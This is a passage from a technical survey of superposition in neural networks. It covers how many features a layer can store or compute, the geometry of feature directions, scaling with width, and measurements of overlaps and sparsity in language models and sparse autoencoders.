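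A calculation supports both suggestions. If a dropped feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs and is read out as its average, its squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is about 0.08 whether the feature is always active or active on 30 per cent of inputs. Giving a dimension to the always-active feature reduces the error by 0.083, while giving it to an opposite pair of the rarer features reduces it by 0.125. But when all features are active on only a small fraction of inputs, the $p^2$ term is negligible, so dropping a more frequent feature adds more error.

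Changing the loss function can change which features a network stores, even if the data stay the same. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained networks with 20 dimensions on 100 features, of which 30 had values up to 6 and 70 had values up to 0.2. When features were active on 10 or 12 per cent of inputs, networks trained in the ordinary way stored all 100. Networks trained adversarially, with half the loss coming from inputs slightly changed to increase the error, stored only the 30 features with values up to 6.

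### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Between a dimension of its own and no direction at all, a feature can occupy part of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues measure this by the feature dimensionality

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert a_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (a_i\cdot a_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j=i$. It is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls as other features overlap with it. A feature with no direction has $D_i = 0$. In an opposite pair, each feature has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. For a million evenly spread directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps in the denominator add up to about 244, so each feature has about 1/244 of a dimension.

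In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity and prove that its sum over all features is at most $d$.

1. Write the overlaps $a_i\cdot a_j$ in an $m\times m$ table and let $g_i$ be its $i$-th row. The diagonal entry is $\lVert a_i\rVert^2$, so $D_i$ is the squared diagonal entry divided by the squared length of the row.
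2. The directions lie in $d$ dimensions, so the rows span a space $V$ of at most $d$ dimensions. Let $e_i$ be the list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $P$ be the perpendicular projection onto $V$. The diagonal entry is $g_i\cdot e_i$. Since $g_i$ lies in $V$, this equals $g_i\cdot Pe_i$, which is at most $\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert Pe_i\rVert$.
3. Squaring and dividing by $\lVert g_i\rVert^2$ gives $D_i \le \lVert Pe_i\rVert^2$. The sum of $\lVert Pe_i\rVert^2$ over all $i$ is the dimension of $V$, which is at most $d$.

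The bound limits how well features can be read out linearly. It does not limit how many features a layer can store, because the shares can be arbitrarily small. For uncorrelated features, $D_i$ is also the squared correlation between feature $i$ and its tied readout, so it is the fraction of the feature's variance that the readout can explain. The sum rule then gives the earlier floor of $1-d/m$ on the average unexplained variance. This floor does not apply to a ReLU readout.

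Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular geometric arrangement of the features.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
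| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions contains many of these small arrangements in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interferes with only a few others. Opposite pairs worked so well that networks used them over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry was probably partly a peculiarity of their model.

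Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain why full use of the dimensions produces such blocks. They rewrite $D_i$ as $\lVert a_i\rVert^2/\kappa_i$, where $\kappa_i$ is the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto direction $i$. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on a perpendicular axis. $\kappa_i$ is 1.5 for each feature in the triangle and 2 for each in the pair, which gives dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2. The five dimensionalities add up to 3, the number of dimensions in the example. They prove that when the sum reaches $d$, every feature lies inside a single block, and the features in a block spread evenly over its dimensions. One block can fill the whole layer, so the blocks need not be small.

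### When sharing beats all or nothing

Scherlis and colleagues used the sum rule to treat dimensions as a fixed total to divide among features. In the best allocation, shifting a small fraction of a dimension from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss. Features that share dimensions therefore have the same marginal benefit, which is the reduction in loss from a small increase in a feature's allocation. A feature gets exactly one dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this shared level once it has a whole dimension, and none if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero.

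They solved the problem exactly for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i z_i^2$, a weighted sum of squared features, with $d$ neurons that square their inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the average loss is

$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\big(\lVert a_i\rVert^2-v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}(a_i\cdot a_j)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the features, here the average of $z_i^4$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Variables that are nearly always close to zero and occasionally large have a higher one. The first sum measures how far each feature's weight is from its target, and the second is the interference. A higher kurtosis increases the first term relative to the second, so overlap becomes less of a problem.

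If every feature has the best possible length, the marginal saving from giving feature $i$ more of a dimension is

$$2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,D_i+2}\right)^2 .$$

When $\kappa>3$, the saving shrinks as $D_i$ grows, so it is best to spread the budget over several features. When $\kappa<3$, the saving grows with $D_i$, so it always helps to move a fraction of a dimension from one feature to another until one has a whole dimension and the other has none. The $d$ features with the largest weights then get a dimension each. When $\kappa=3$, the saving doesn't depend on $D_i$.

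Sparsity favours sharing because it raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and takes one of two opposite values when active, its kurtosis is $1/p$, and sharing is best when the feature is active on less than a third of inputs. If its active values are spread evenly between a negative limit and its positive opposite, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, and sharing is best below 60 per cent.

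In the example layer, a feature is active on one input in 20,000, which gives a kurtosis of 20,000 in the two-value case. If all the other features have the same weight $v$, the solution gives a feature its own dimension only if its weight is at least about $240v$, drops it only if its weight is less than about $v/40$, and otherwise makes it share dimensions with other features.

Shi and colleagues stress that the threshold of 3 is specific to this loss. But Scherlis and colleagues found the same three outcomes when they trained their network with a ReLU or GELU instead of a square activation. The geometry differed from that of Elhage and colleagues' networks. All the features that shared dimensions formed one large block, where each overlapped with many others, and there was no wide region in which features stayed at half a dimension.

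### Power-law frequencies

Real features have very unequal frequencies. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how this affects the loss as a layer gets wider. They trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues on up to 10,240 features. In most runs, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature was proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes rare features rarer. On average, one feature was active per input, and each active feature had a value between 0 and 2.

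Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights at each training step. With positive weight decay, the networks stored little more than the $d$ most frequent features, with little overlap, and left the others near zero length. With negative weight decay, which pushed every direction towards length 1, they stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions. This worked for every frequency distribution tested, so the two regimes could be compared on the same data.

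When a network stores only the most frequent features, its loss equals the total frequency of the features it leaves out times 4/3, the average squared value of an active feature. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$. If a layer of width $d$ stores the $d$ most common features, the total frequency of the others falls roughly as $1/d^{\alpha-1}$. For $\alpha=1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13 per cent. The loss follows a power law in width only if the feature frequencies follow a power law.

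When a network stores all the features, the loss comes from interference between them. In a layer of width $d$, the squared overlaps between features are of order $1/d$, so the loss falls as $1/d$. Liu and colleagues found this scaling for feature frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly and as a power law, as long as the distribution was not too uneven.

In these networks, the roughly $d^2/2$ most frequent stored features, or all of them if there were fewer, had directions longer than 1 and average squared overlaps close to the Welch bound. The less frequent features had shorter directions and larger overlaps. With 1,000 features, a width of about 45 was enough for all of them to be in the well-separated group. In the example layer, $d^2/2$ is 8.4 million, far more than its million features.

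Liu and colleagues connect the number $d^2/2$ to a theorem about equiangular tight frames, which are sets of directions that all overlap equally and as little as possible. Such a set contains at most $d(d+1)/2$ real directions, but this bound applies only when the overlaps are perfectly equal. Random directions have an average squared overlap of about $1/d$ however many there are, so $d^2/2$ describes where these trained networks divided their features and does not limit how many features can have low average interference.

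If $\alpha$ is large, the poorly separated features dominate the loss. Their total frequency is roughly proportional to $(d^2)^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so their part of the loss falls as $1/d^{2(\alpha-1)}$. The measured exponents for networks with strong superposition followed the rule

$$\text{loss} \propto \frac{1}{d^{\,\max\{1,\;2(\alpha-1)\}}} .$$

The exponent stays at 1 until $\alpha=1.5$ and then rises, reaching 2 at $\alpha=2$. Liu and colleagues derived the two extremes with heuristic arguments, but they found the rule that joins them by observation and couldn't predict where the transition occurs. They also compared the $1/d$ law with the losses of language models, whose layers do much more than store and reconstruct features.

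### The width at which every feature is worth storing

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks without the negative weight decay that had forced earlier networks to store every feature. They used 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency, with an average of 50 active at a time. At small widths the networks split these statistically identical features into two groups, one with directions of similar length and one with directions of almost zero length. As the width grew, the first group expanded until it contained every feature. The networks always stored more features than they had dimensions.

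A layer can store some features and ignore other, identical ones because each stored feature adds interference to all the others. The variance of this interference is proportional to the number of stored features that are active, divided by $d$. Ignoring half the features halves this variance for the rest, so a narrow layer can have a lower total loss than if it stored all of them badly.

To estimate the critical width at which a network stores everything, they compared the two ways of treating one feature. For a small activation probability $p$, leaving it out costs about $4p/3$ with their feature values, whatever the width. Storing it in a layer that stores all $m$ features costs about

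$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{p\,k}{d}\,\ln\frac{m}{k},$$

where $k=pm$ is the average number of active features. The second cost is lower once $d$ exceeds a constant times $k\ln(m/k)$, and the critical widths of the trained networks followed this scaling.

For the example layer, $k\ln(m/k)$ is about 500, so 4,096 dimensions should be well above the critical width. By the formula, the loss from storing all million features is about 6 per cent of the loss from dropping them all. A threshold of one half needs about 5,500 dimensions to average at most one false positive per input. Storing a feature can therefore be worthwhile at widths where thresholding would often give the wrong answer, because the loss averages small errors instead of counting mistakes.

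Well below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to $k$ and depends weakly on $d$. Well above it, the loss grows roughly as $k^2$ and falls as $1/d$. Liu and colleagues had found the loss roughly proportional to the number of active features, but their networks had at most about seven active, and the quadratic law applies to large $k$.

As the layer widens, features enter roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent. Jain found the opposite, but here every feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, because the last features to enter are the rarest and reduce the loss least. Unequal frequencies also lower the loss, because the frequent features get more space.

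### Features that occur together

Apart from the two-feature calculation, the results above assume independent features. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were always active together, with independent values, and on groups in which only one feature could be active at a time. Mutually exclusive features tended to have directions that overlapped negatively, often in opposite pairs. Features that occurred together had perpendicular directions when there was room, nearby directions when there was less, and shared a single direction when there was less still.

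In one example, a network had two dimensions for six features, which came in three pairs whose members always occurred together. When the pairs were rare, the six feature directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became more frequent, the two directions in each pair moved closer until the network stored only the sum of the pair. When the features were very frequent, the solution was the same as principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features that vary most and discards the others.

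In a larger network with two groups of co-occurring features, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, although the network stored more features than it had dimensions. The overlap was between features from different groups, which rarely appeared together. The sharing inequality favours this arrangement. This arrangement also means that the features active on a real input may interfere less than 50 features chosen at random.

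Prieto and colleagues found a different arrangement with data from real text. Their networks had to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the words' directions clustered by meaning, into groups such as sports, names and verbs. The science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions. The months lay in a circle in calendar order, because each month occurs most often with its neighbours.

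If overlap were always a cost, related words should be the last to overlap. Prieto and colleagues explain the clusters by writing out what an accurate linear readout requires. The readout of feature $i$ is $\lVert a_i\rVert^2z_i$ plus interference. If the readout is exact, then

$$\text{interference} = \big(1-\lVert a_i\rVert^2\big)\,z_i ,$$

so the interference supplies the part of the signal that the feature's own short direction leaves out. This is possible for all features at once if their values vary in at most $d$ independent ways. Text comes close enough to this for related words to supply much of each other's signal.

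For example, when the network received the word "Christmas" alone, it reconstructed a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. In ordinary passages, words such as "December" and "day" raised the value, and interference improved the result in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Christmas". If all twelve months appeared, their contributions almost cancelled out. Words related to the Beatles depended on context even more. The network hardly reconstructed them when they appeared alone, but in context it explained more than half their variance.

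The same network used its ReLU to filter out harmful interference. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough to explain half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU to reach that threshold. Groups of words changed at different widths. As the layer grew, the months became perpendicular while the Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement.

Weight decay strengthened the clusters, but it reduced superposition in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. These results are compatible because weight decay penalises the total squared length of the feature directions. Storing $m$ independent features and filtering out the interference takes directions of length about 1, so the total is about $m$. Projecting features onto $d$ shared patterns takes a total of only $d$. Independent features have no shared patterns, so the network reduces this total by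 dropping features. When features are correlated, it can keep many of them along short, overlapping directions.

Correlation also explains why Elhage and colleagues saw related features merge while Prieto and colleagues saw them stay distinct. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the two features in a pair switched on and off together and were related to no other feature. Most of their variation lay in their sum, so a network without room for both kept only the sum, from which the two features cannot be told apart. In text, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, and each word is a different mixture of them, so a network that keeps only those patterns can still represent words differently.

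Relying on co-occurrence makes a network less accurate in unusual contexts. A network that uses "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas" will read out "Christmas" weakly in a text about Christmas in July. This hardly raises the average loss because such texts are rare. Overlap between features still causes errors, but training shifts them to combinations that seldom occur.

A meaningful arrangement isn't evidence that a network stores its features accurately. The network still placed words in the right clusters when it explained less than 30 per cent of their variance, because it reconstructed them mostly from shared patterns. A circle may not involve overlapping features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 on data in which no two numbers were correlated, and its number vectors still formed circles. The network needed the sine and cosine of an angle to do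 the addition, and it kept each as a separate linear feature.

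## How many features can a layer compute, as opposed to store?

A layer of width $d$ whose parameters can be set to compute any chosen list of new features can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ of them, or one to two million for $d = 4{,}096$. A layer of the same width can store exponentially many features in $d$ if few are active at once. The limit on computation matters because a stored feature affects the output only if a later layer acts on it.

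Keeping a feature in a transformer's residual stream takes almost no further computation, since later layers only add to the stream. Computing a new feature takes weights to specify which old features it depends on and the direction in which to write the result. One neuron can compute the AND of two yes-or-no features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2-1)$, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so a network cannot give every pair its own neuron.

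### Counting the parameters

Adler and Shavit derive their limit by counting parameter settings. A task is an ordered list of $m'$ pairs of input features, and the network must output the AND of each pair. The architecture is the same for every list and only the parameters change, so different lists need different parameter settings. There must therefore be at least as many settings as lists.

With a million input features, naming one pair takes $\log_2(5\times10^{11})$, or about 39 bits. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix with 8 bits per weight holds 134 million bits, enough to specify about 3.5 million ANDs. A transformer layer with four times as many neurons as stream dimensions has eight times as many weights, which raises the limit to about 28 million. Nothing in this argument depends on the activation function or the feature directions. In general, the available bits grow as $d^2$ and the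 cost of each output grows as $\log m'$, so

$$m' = O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\log d}\right).$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, $d^2/\log d$ is 1.4 million using base-2 logarithms and 2.0 million using natural logarithms. The formula leaves out a constant, so these figures give only the order of magnitude.

The order of the list matters because each output has a direction fixed in advance. If the network can choose the directions itself, specifying a pair takes only about 17 bits, and the limit for the single matrix rises from 3.5 million to about 7.7 million.

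Allowing mistakes does not remove the limit. If one parameter setting served two lists and was correct for each on at least 90 per cent of inputs, the correct outputs for the two lists would have to agree on at least 80 per cent of inputs. Adler and Shavit construct a large collection of lists, any two of which agree less often than this, so each still needs its own setting. They measure errors only on inputs that activate one of the listed pairs, because on most other inputs the right answer is zero everywhere, and a network that always output zero would score well.

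The same counting argument applies to moving each stored feature to a different feature's direction, a task that involves no logic. A million features have $10^6!$ possible rearrangements, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits, more than one bit per weight in the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also build a network that computes any such list with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. The lower bound is about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. For a million outputs, these formulas give roughly 20,000 and 4,500 neurons, ignoring unknown constant factors. In the simplest case, where each input feature appears in only one pair, the network works as follows.

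1. The network estimates each input feature by averaging the neurons that store it.
2. Each output has a small random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call its output channel. Both of its input features feed all of these neurons with weight 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1. The neurons receive 1 if both features are present, 0 if one is and −1 if neither is, so after the ReLU they are active only when the AND is true.
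3. Averaging over the channel gives the value of the AND. Channels overlap slightly, and the averaging dilutes the stray activity this causes.
4. The network stores the result in a new random code and uses thresholds to round it to exactly 0 or 1.

The steps produce an intermediate list of all the features, which would defeat the purpose if the network had to hold it. But multiplying the large matrices together in advance leaves only matrices whose dimensions match the number of neurons.

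Output channels collide if one feature appears in many pairs. Adler and Shavit therefore use a separate method for common features, which appear in more than $m'^{1/4}$ of the $m'$ outputs (about 32 for a million outputs). Each common feature has a reusable random set of neurons, and the network computes the AND of two common features in the neurons their sets share. Pairs of one common and one rare feature need a third method.

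The two bounds nearly match when at most two input features are active. For $k$ active features, the construction needs up to about $k\,2^k\log m$ times as many neurons. With $k = 50$ and $m$ = 1,000,000, that factor is about $10^{18}$, so the construction does not show that a layer with 50 active features can approach $d^2/\log d$.

### Computing every pair at once

The counting limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any list. A network built for one particular function, such as the AND of every pair of $m$ features, can need far fewer neurons, even if it has many more outputs, because it needs no parameters to specify which function to compute.

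Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use random connections to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features in a layer of width $d$. Each neuron connects to each input feature with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$ and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are present. The AND of two features is read by averaging the roughly $\log^4 m$ neurons connected to both. This average is at least 1 when both features are present, but it can also be above zero when one or both are absent, because other active features can switch on the same neurons. If the number of active features $k$ is fixed, a width of about $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ keeps this error below $\varepsilon$ for every pair and every input.

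This width grows very slowly with $m$, but it is enormous for any realistic $m$. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ for a million features, and with natural logarithms it is still 1.3 billion. At a width of 4,096 the recipe for the connections fails because it would require a connection probability of about 3.

Lowering the connection probability doesn't make the construction work when 50 features are active. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, each neuron has to connect to about 4 per cent of a million features for every pair to share at least one neuron. Each neuron then connects to two active features on average. When only one member of a pair is present, about 87 per cent of the neurons the pair shares are active anyway, because they also connect to other active features.

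If the input features are in superposition, the required width grows to about $\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2$ times powers of $\log m$. That is far below what the counting limit would require for an arbitrary list of 500 billion outputs. The two results are compatible because the all-pairs layer computes the AND of every pair, so its weights don't have to select particular ones. A later layer that uses a few million particular ANDs has to select them with its own weights, and the counting limit applies to that layer.

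Storing all the ANDs would also take many dimensions. An input with 50 active features makes 1,225 pairwise ANDs true, so $k$ is 1,225 instead of 50. By the estimate $d \ge 8k\ln m$, a layer would need about 264,000 dimensions to store the ANDs and read them with a cut-off at one half. A network therefore has to compute and pass on only some of the combinations.

Even a network that gives each AND its own neuron needs a wider input than one that only reads single features. The neuron adds two readouts and applies a cut-off. With every pair in play, the cut-off must lie below the sum of the two weakest readouts of present features and above the strongest readout of a present feature plus the strongest of an absent one. Li and colleagues prove that for random directions and typical inputs this takes

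$$d \approx k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2 ,$$

or about 9,300 dimensions for the example layer's features, compared with 3,200 for reading the features one at a time.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. Finding a combination such as "French and about a dog" with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

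### Errors between layers

A network that computes in several steps feeds approximate results from each step into the next, and the errors can grow exponentially with depth. A loose standard for readability makes this worse. Hänni and colleagues show that if only a tiny margin separates the cases where a feature is present from those where it is absent, it may be impossible for any further layer to separate the AND of two features.

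Each computing layer can be followed by a correction layer, which takes in slightly wrong values and returns the same yes-or-no features with smaller errors. This works for up to about $d^{1.5}$ features at width $d$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 262,000 features at a width of 4,096. By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network of width about $m^{2/3}k^2$ can carry out a long sequence of logical steps on $m$ features, provided at most $k$ are active at every step. For a million features with 50 active, that width is 25 million before logarithmic factors, which is more than one dimension per feature, so the result is informative only for much sparser features.

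Correction relies on yes-or-no features. A readout of 0.93 can be rounded to 1 because 1 is the only value a present feature can have. If a feature's strength varies continuously, 0.93 may be the correct value, and rounding would lose information. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to yes-or-no features as a limitation of their model.

### Does training find such solutions?

Elhage and colleagues trained an early example, a network that had to output the absolute value of each feature. This normally takes two neurons per feature because $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. With sparse features and too few neurons, the network shared neurons between features. When one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU removed the error. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their own output channels in small networks trained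 in the ordinary way.

Researchers have argued most about a task with 100 sparse inputs and 50 neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network to output $z+\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every input $z$. The inputs passed through a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions. The network reached a lower loss than one that devotes a neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the rest. They called this "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

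Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Its 100 directions overlap slightly, so the copy of $z$ that reaches the output contains interference. The neurons can therefore lower the loss by cancelling that interference as well as by computing ReLUs. When they removed the interference from the task, the advantage disappeared. When they continued training a network without the interference it had been trained with, its loss immediately rose to that of the simple solution. They could not fully explain the original network, because a solution they built from the interference pattern alone beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network's loss.

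In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network computed half the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, as it did with every other exponent above 2 that they tried. Under squared error, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of one half. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen, which favours spreading the errors out.

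In the fourth-power network, each feature activated 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. The output weights were close to a scaled inverse of this code. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every case. A version of the network with the same code and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features.

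This is good evidence that training can produce shared computation similar to the random connections of Hänni and colleagues. It is weak evidence about how many features a layer can compute, because the network had 10,000 weights for 100 very simple functions, which is far from the counting limit. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs AND task itself, also with plenty of parameters but a limited number of neurons. Language models are not trained on squared error or its fourth power, so we cannot predict from these experiments which solution they learn.

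### Does performance follow parameters while storage follows width?

The number of weights in a transformer grows roughly as $d^2L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, while the total width of its layers grows as $dL$. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) uses this difference to argue that superposition cannot be a complete account of how models represent features. Earlier measurements showed that a language model's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and only slightly on its shape. If model B has twice the width of model A and a quarter of the layers, the two have the same number of weights and about the same loss.

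Katta assumes that two models with the same loss have learned the same features and divides those features evenly among the layers. B has a quarter of the other model's layers and twice its width, so each layer of B holds four times as many features, or twice as many per dimension. Katta argues that this denser packing requires sparser features. But the data determine how sparse a feature is, and both models saw the same data. Katta concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory or models of equal loss do not learn the same features.

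The assumption that different networks learn the same features rests on a single citation, and small networks contradict it. In the squared-error experiment of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, all 100 features were interchangeable and the network kept 50. Another training run could keep a different 50 and reach the same loss, and two random sets of 50 would share only 25 features on average. Features in real text differ in frequency and importance, so two language models probably agree about the most useful ones. They could still differ in the many rare features that each lower the loss slightly, and those matter most for a capacity limit.

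The inference that denser packing requires sparser features is also weak. It works only if model A's layers already hold as many features as the features' sparsity allows. The residual stream also carries features from one layer to the next, so a transformer's layers don't store separate sets of features. If the stream keeps all of them, the last layers of A and B hold the same number of features, and B is less crowded because it is twice as wide.

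Parameter count is not always a reliable guide to performance either. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 8 neurons to evaluate a logical formula made of eight four-way ANDs. They then split each neuron into two and divided its input connections between them, keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. Test accuracy rose from 78.7 to 88.7 per cent with a random division and to 99.4 per cent when the division followed the formula. The second result is partly due to the choice of connections, which contains information about the task that a count of non-zero weights leaves out. The gain from the random division shows that extra neurons help by reducing collisions. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

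Katta's comparison fits the counting limit well if computation, not storage, constrains the two models. If A has 32 layers of width 4,096 and B has 8 layers of width 8,192, summing $d^2/\ln d$ over the layers gives about 65 million computed features for A and 60 million for B. A construction by Bushnaq and Mendel at Apollo Research also supports this explanation. It fits many small networks, few of them active at once, into one large network, and the number that fit depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count.

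## What do measurements of trained language models show?

The capacity formulas use four quantities for a layer: its width, the overlaps between its feature directions, the number of active features $k$ and the total number of features $m$. For a trained language model, researchers know only the width exactly. They can measure overlaps between directions that they take from the weights or learn from the activations. They estimate $k$ and $m$ mostly with sparse autoencoders, and both estimates depend on settings the researchers choose.

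### Overlaps in the output layer

A language model's output layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as features and the rows as their directions. They scaled every row to length 1 and computed the pairwise overlaps in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/d$, as in the small networks they had trained to store every feature. The measurements were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

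This match doesn't show that training packs the rows efficiently, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, and no arrangement can do much better when directions far outnumber dimensions. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps in their small networks were usually more equal in size than those of random vectors, but they did not make this comparison for the language models.

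GPT-2's mean squared overlap is probably far above the random level of $1/768$. The model uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its output layer, so Luisto's average overlap of 0.27 implies a mean squared overlap of at least $0.27^2 = 0.073$, about 56 times the random level. Much of this overlap may be harmless at the output, because a component common to all rows adds the same amount to every token's score, and the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

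Liu and colleagues also fitted the models' losses on four text datasets with the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0 ,$$

where $C$ and $a$ are the same for all models and $L_0$ is a separate constant for each combination of family and dataset. The exponent $a$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 they expect if the loss comes from interference of order $1/d$. But wider models are also deeper, and the number of parameters in these families grows roughly as $d^{2.5}$. For the Chinchilla models from DeepMind, the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, which gives an exponent in $d$ of about 0.88. Any mechanism that explains the dependence on parameters would therefore predict nearly the same exponent. Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism still to be established.

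### Overlaps in learned dictionaries

Most features have no row in the output layer, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, which learn one direction for each dictionary entry. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 24 published dictionaries and 16 matrices of neuron output weights from a small hybrid model. The directions lay in spaces of 576 to 4,096 dimensions, with 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension.

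For each set, they took the best linear readout of every feature, scaled so that it responds with 1 to its own feature, and averaged its squared responses to all the others. They divided this average by the smallest value that any $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions allow, $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, the quantity behind the Welch bound. The resulting ratio depends only on the leverage of each feature,

$$\ell_i = a_i^\top\Big(\sum_j a_j a_j^\top\Big)^{-1} a_i .$$

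Leverage is the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets under its best linear readout, just as feature dimensionality is the fraction it gets under the tied one. The leverages add up to $d$. The squared responses of the best readout to all the other features add up to $1/\ell_i - 1$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{d}{m(m-d)}\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{\ell_i} - m\Big).$$

It equals 1 exactly when every feature has the same leverage, $d/m$.

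| Directions | Ratio to the minimum |
|---|---|
| Random directions, 7 sets of matching shape | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders for a randomly initialised model, 10 layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| The 40 published sets | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Random directions almost reach the minimum, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence that training found a good arrangement. All 40 published sets did slightly worse than random directions of the same shape. The randomly initialised model in the second row is an untrained copy of SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. The autoencoders for the trained version had higher ratios at all ten layers, although they used the same training recipe and data. The uneven leverage therefore seems to come from what the model learned, but this comparison exists for only one model.

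Even the highest ratio, at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, raises the typical interference on the best linear readout by only about 10 per cent, but the effect on the worst feature is larger. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before there is at least one feature that no linear readout and cut-off can detect correctly on every input. For the published sets, this happened at between 13 and 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions of the same shape. With 50 active features, each of the 40 sets therefore has at least one feature that any such readout will miss or falsely report on some input. The calculation does not measure how often language models receive such inputs.

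The ratio also gives little information about the overlaps that would affect a tied readout, because it is based on the best linear readout, which can avoid a component that all directions share. It doesn't detect duplicates either. Several copies of one set of perpendicular directions have a ratio of exactly 1, although no decoder can tell the copies apart.

### How many features are active at once?

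*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) was an early attempt to measure activation sparsity. The method learns a dictionary for a model's activations and expresses each activation vector as a sum of dictionary directions with non-negative coefficients. Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated the number of active features in synthetic data, where the true number was known. A better measure divided the sum of the coefficients by the largest one, so that coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 count as two features. A related measure also included the reconstruction error. Both were accurate up to about 20 active features and then levelled off.

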